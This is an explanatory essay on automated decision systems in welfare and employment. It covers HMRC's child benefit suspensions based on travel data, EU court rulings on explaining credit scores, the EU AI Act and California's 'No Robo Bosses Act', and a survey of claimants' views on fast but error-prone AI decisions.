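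Officials understood the Robodebt calculation and carried on, which makes the scheme a strong counterexample to the idea that opacity causes these failures. The legal advice was hidden, but publishing the formula would not have revealed it. People who received the demands also often didn't understand how the government had arrived at them.

Visibility is still useful. Tribunal members and lawyers could show what was wrong with a debt by doing the arithmetic for one person, but they would have needed a large set of outcomes to show what was wrong with a model like Rotterdam's. Even with this proof, the scheme continued until someone with the power to stop it had to respond.

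### Child benefit stopped on travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but some keep receiving the benefit after they move abroad. To find them, HMRC compared two sets of records about the same people, a method called data matching. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how this went wrong.

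In 2024 HMRC ran a pilot on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office compared their details with airline records and identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Both departments knew the records could be misleading, because they included people who had booked a flight and cancelled, and did not show anyone returning by ferry or train. Experienced staff therefore looked for signs that each person was still working for a UK employer, and removed 527 people. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 claimants while it made enquiries, and found 61 per cent of them ineligible.

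HMRC then expanded the exercise in August 2025 with three changes. It dropped the employment check at the start, because the experienced staff were not available and it thought the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. It sent people who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page form with 73 questions. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. Nobody had planned this last change, and the share of claimants who matched stayed about the same, so HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun. By October HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 families.

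HMRC could have used its pilot data to estimate the effect of dropping the employment check. With the check, 1,411 of the 3,656 people it investigated were eligible, or 39 per cent. Without it, HMRC would have investigated 4,183 people, of whom 1,938, or 46 per cent, were eligible or had evidence of a job in the UK. In the rollout, about 60 per cent of those investigated were eligible, so the missing check explains only part of the increase. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. The longer search period probably contributed, since it brought in claims for children born after the parent's time abroad.

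The errors fell heavily on Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin and across the land border. John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, reported in a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 of the 826 families investigated there (90 per cent) were eligible, compared with about 60 per cent elsewhere. If Northern Ireland had the same share of enquiries in the pilot, it would have had about 127, enough for a regional breakdown to reveal a gap of that size.

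The matching rule was simple and HMRC knew its weaknesses, so opacity does not explain this failure either. According to HMRC's internal auditors, no single senior official was responsible for the exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk of removing the check. Operational and policy staff had decided to remove it at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it made no automated decisions, because staff suspended each payment by hand. But those staff had less information than the pilot's staff, who had looked at employment records first.

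### What the count of stopped payments shows

*The Detail*, a Northern Irish news site, exposed the stopped payments, and a joint investigation with the *Guardian* showed that the problem extended across the UK. Journalists and officials have since given very different figures for how many families were entitled to the money. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* cites HMRC's count of 3,673 up to 31 October 2025. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports a figure of 17,048, or 71 per cent, from HMRC's update to MPs on the position at the end of December.

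HMRC has since withdrawn both figures. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that HMRC had mistakenly counted cases it had assessed but never opened. The corrected figures in Marks's letter are as follows.

| Position in | Eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% |
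| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

In December, 92 per cent of the flags appeared to be wrong. By February, the figure for the same flags had fallen to 59 per cent, because HMRC closed eligible families' cases faster than ineligible ones'. Eligible families had a strong reason to reply quickly, and from late October HMRC could reinstate many payments after checking employment records. Most findings of ineligibility came in January and February.

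Even the July figures don't show exactly who was eligible. HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, so its count of ineligible families may include some who were entitled to the benefit but gave up or never saw the letter. Some of those who confirmed their eligibility by telephone without documents may also have been living abroad. A thorough investigation of a random sample of closed cases could reveal both errors.

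HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026. It now checks employment first and gives people a month to reply before it suspends anything. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39 per cent in the first rollout. The new process looks better targeted, but HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by then, and the first rollout showed that early closures may differ greatly from the rest.

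The exercise found thousands of people who were not entitled to the money, and HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. HMRC tracked the losses it had prevented, but could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited on average for their payments to resume. Without measuring the harm to eligible families, it can hardly weigh the payments it wrongly stopped against those it would otherwise have wrongly made. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

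### What the EU court requires people to be told

A person flagged by a system may be able to show that the result is wrong if they know how the system reached it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice has ruled on how these rules apply to scores.

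The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused a person a loan, the person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of the calculation but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, while the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

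Benefits agencies often make a similar argument, that staff take the final decision. The court did not specify how heavily someone must rely on a score, but an agency whose staff almost always act on a flag would struggle to argue that the flag was only advice.

The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found her a poor risk. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the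 regulator or court, which then decides what she may see.

Such an explanation amounts to a paired-case test on the person's own file. In an invented example, a company tells an applicant that she scored 48 out of 100, that it requires 50, and that she would have scored 53 if she had lived at one address in the past three years instead of three. She can then check whether the company has her addresses right. A consumer group that collected a few hundred such explanations could see how often the number of addresses decided the outcome. The group could not tell from them whether people with three addresses were worse customers, and the company could choose which details to vary.

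### Duties under the AI Act and California's law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on "deployers", who are roughly the operators of AI systems. The strictest apply to high-risk uses, which include deciding who receives essential public benefits, reclaiming those benefits, and hiring or dismissing workers. A deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Public bodies must register their use of the system and, before they start, assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

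The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them.

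However, the Act generally does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. Robodebt's division by 26 would probably fall outside the Act, as would a search for claimants who had spent 12 weeks abroad. Two of the three benefit systems described here could therefore have operated in the EU without any of these duties.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, an employment law called the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains that it applies to scores, classifications and recommendations derived from data analytics and statistical modelling as well as AI. Employers may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use it if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete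 or misleading.

The employer must then tell the worker that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. On request, it must also describe the worker's data that the system used, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Both articles give 1 July 2027 as the date the law takes effect, though National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives 1 January. The state's labour commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

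The law is narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring and promotion. It does not define "primarily relies", so an employer might avoid the duty to corroborate by claiming that the system was only one of several factors.

### Which duties produce evidence

These laws require a lot of documentation, but only some of it would show an operator what a system treats as bad and how its errors are distributed.

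California's duty to corroborate can produce such evidence if the reviewer looks beyond the data the system used. One of the National Law Review articles gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags a worker for chronic absence. The reviewer finds in the personnel file that the worker was on legally protected leave. If the employer records such findings, it will learn that its system treats protected leave as misconduct. But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate a result with the same data the system used, and a reviewer who only confirms that the timecards show 20 absences won't find out about the leave.

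The AI Act's monitoring duty depends on what the deployer chooses to monitor. HMRC monitored its exercise, but it had no direct measures of claimants' experience and realised it needed to act only when calls rose in October. Investigators need logs of what the system did to recalculate old scores or compare groups. Keeping logs for six months may not be enough, though, since Robodebt took more than four years to reach its decisive court case.

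An assessment written before a system starts is a prediction, and it becomes evidence only if someone later compares it with what happened. In its equality assessment, HMRC predicted that eligible people affected by the exercise would face a "small additional administrational burden". But their payments had stopped, and many had to answer 73 questions. HMRC had met its duty to consider claimants in advance, but nobody revised the assessment when the process changed.

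Notices and registration reveal least about a system's values. A notice that an employer relied on a system and that a person corroborated its output would read the same whether the reviewer spent an hour or ten seconds on the case. Notices help indirectly, because people who know about a system can ask for explanations and complain. Public registers can help in the same way, but some of the Dutch cities' entries were out of date or wrong.

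None of the duties described here requires an operator to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases or publish its false-alarm rate for each group. An operator could comply with all of them and still not know what it had missed or how its errors were distributed across groups.

### What claimants would trade for speed

An operator that had measured its errors would still have to decide how many to accept in return for benefits such as faster decisions. Agencies often publicise their speed. Australia's government said in its annual report for 2019–20 that it had processed 1.3 million claims for unemployment benefit in 55 days, a number that would normally take two and a half years. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked what the public, and claimants in particular, would give up for faster decisions.

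A total of 3,249 people took part in three online surveys. In the first two, participants read that an AI system would decide a benefit claim some weeks sooner than a public servant but wrongly reject more applicants. They then marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the third survey, participants chose between two AI systems.

| Survey | People | Share who were claimants | Time saved by AI | Extra wrongful rejections |
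|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, representative sample | 987 | 20% | 1 to 6 weeks of 8 | 5 to 30% |
| UK, Universal Credit | 1,462 | 48% | 0 to 3 weeks of 4 | 0 to 20% |
| US, choice between AI systems | 800 | 50% | 0 to 50% of 40 working days | 0 to 50% |

On average, people in the first survey would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and people in the second would accept 5 points more. These averages are approximate, partly because respondents may have interpreted "5% more" in different ways. If public servants wrongly reject 30 per cent of applicants, 5 per cent more could mean 35 per cent or 31.5 per cent. The third survey avoided this ambiguity by giving the resulting rates.

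The overall averages hide a difference between claimants and non-claimants. Claimants' answers were 5.9 points less favourable to AI on a 100-point scale in the first survey and 5.7 points in the second. The gap is modest, but the average of a representative sample mostly reflects the larger group. If non-claimants averaged 50, claimants averaged 44 and one person in five was a claimant, the overall average would be 48.8, which is 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.8 from the claimants'.

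Claimants seem to object to AI because they value speed less, rather than because they fear wrongful rejection more. In the third survey, they gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and gave errors about 9 per cent less weight. Dong and colleagues suggest that other things may matter more to claimants, but the surveys did not establish what.

Some participants had to answer as they thought the other group would. In the UK survey, they earned an extra £0.03 for each answer within 5 points of the other group's actual average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by 0.9 points, an error small enough to be due to chance. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits, knew claimants or expected to claim soon did not predict claimants' answers noticeably better.

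The evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them is strongest in the UK survey, for which Dong and colleagues had registered the prediction in advance. In the first American survey, both groups guessed wrong, non-claimants by 6.4 points and claimants by 4.8, and the margins of error overlapped widely. In the third survey, claimants judged the importance of speed to non-claimants fairly well, but they misjudged the importance of errors to non-claimants by more than non-claimants misjudged it for claimants. Non-claimants misjudged claimants in all three surveys.

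In the UK survey, a right of appeal to a public servant had such a small effect on people's preferences that it could be due to chance, although *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes appeals as slightly increasing trust. That summary comes from the Max Planck Society, whose institute led the research.

These choices were hypothetical, so respondents lost no money if the AI made a mistake. The surveys also asked about wrongful rejections, not accusations of fraud, which claimants might weigh differently. Even so, an agency that uses public opinion to decide how many errors to accept has good reason to survey claimants separately instead of asking other people to imagine their views. HMRC took a step in this direction when it restarted its child benefit checks, consulting outside groups about its letters and telephoning claimants to find out whether they had understood them.
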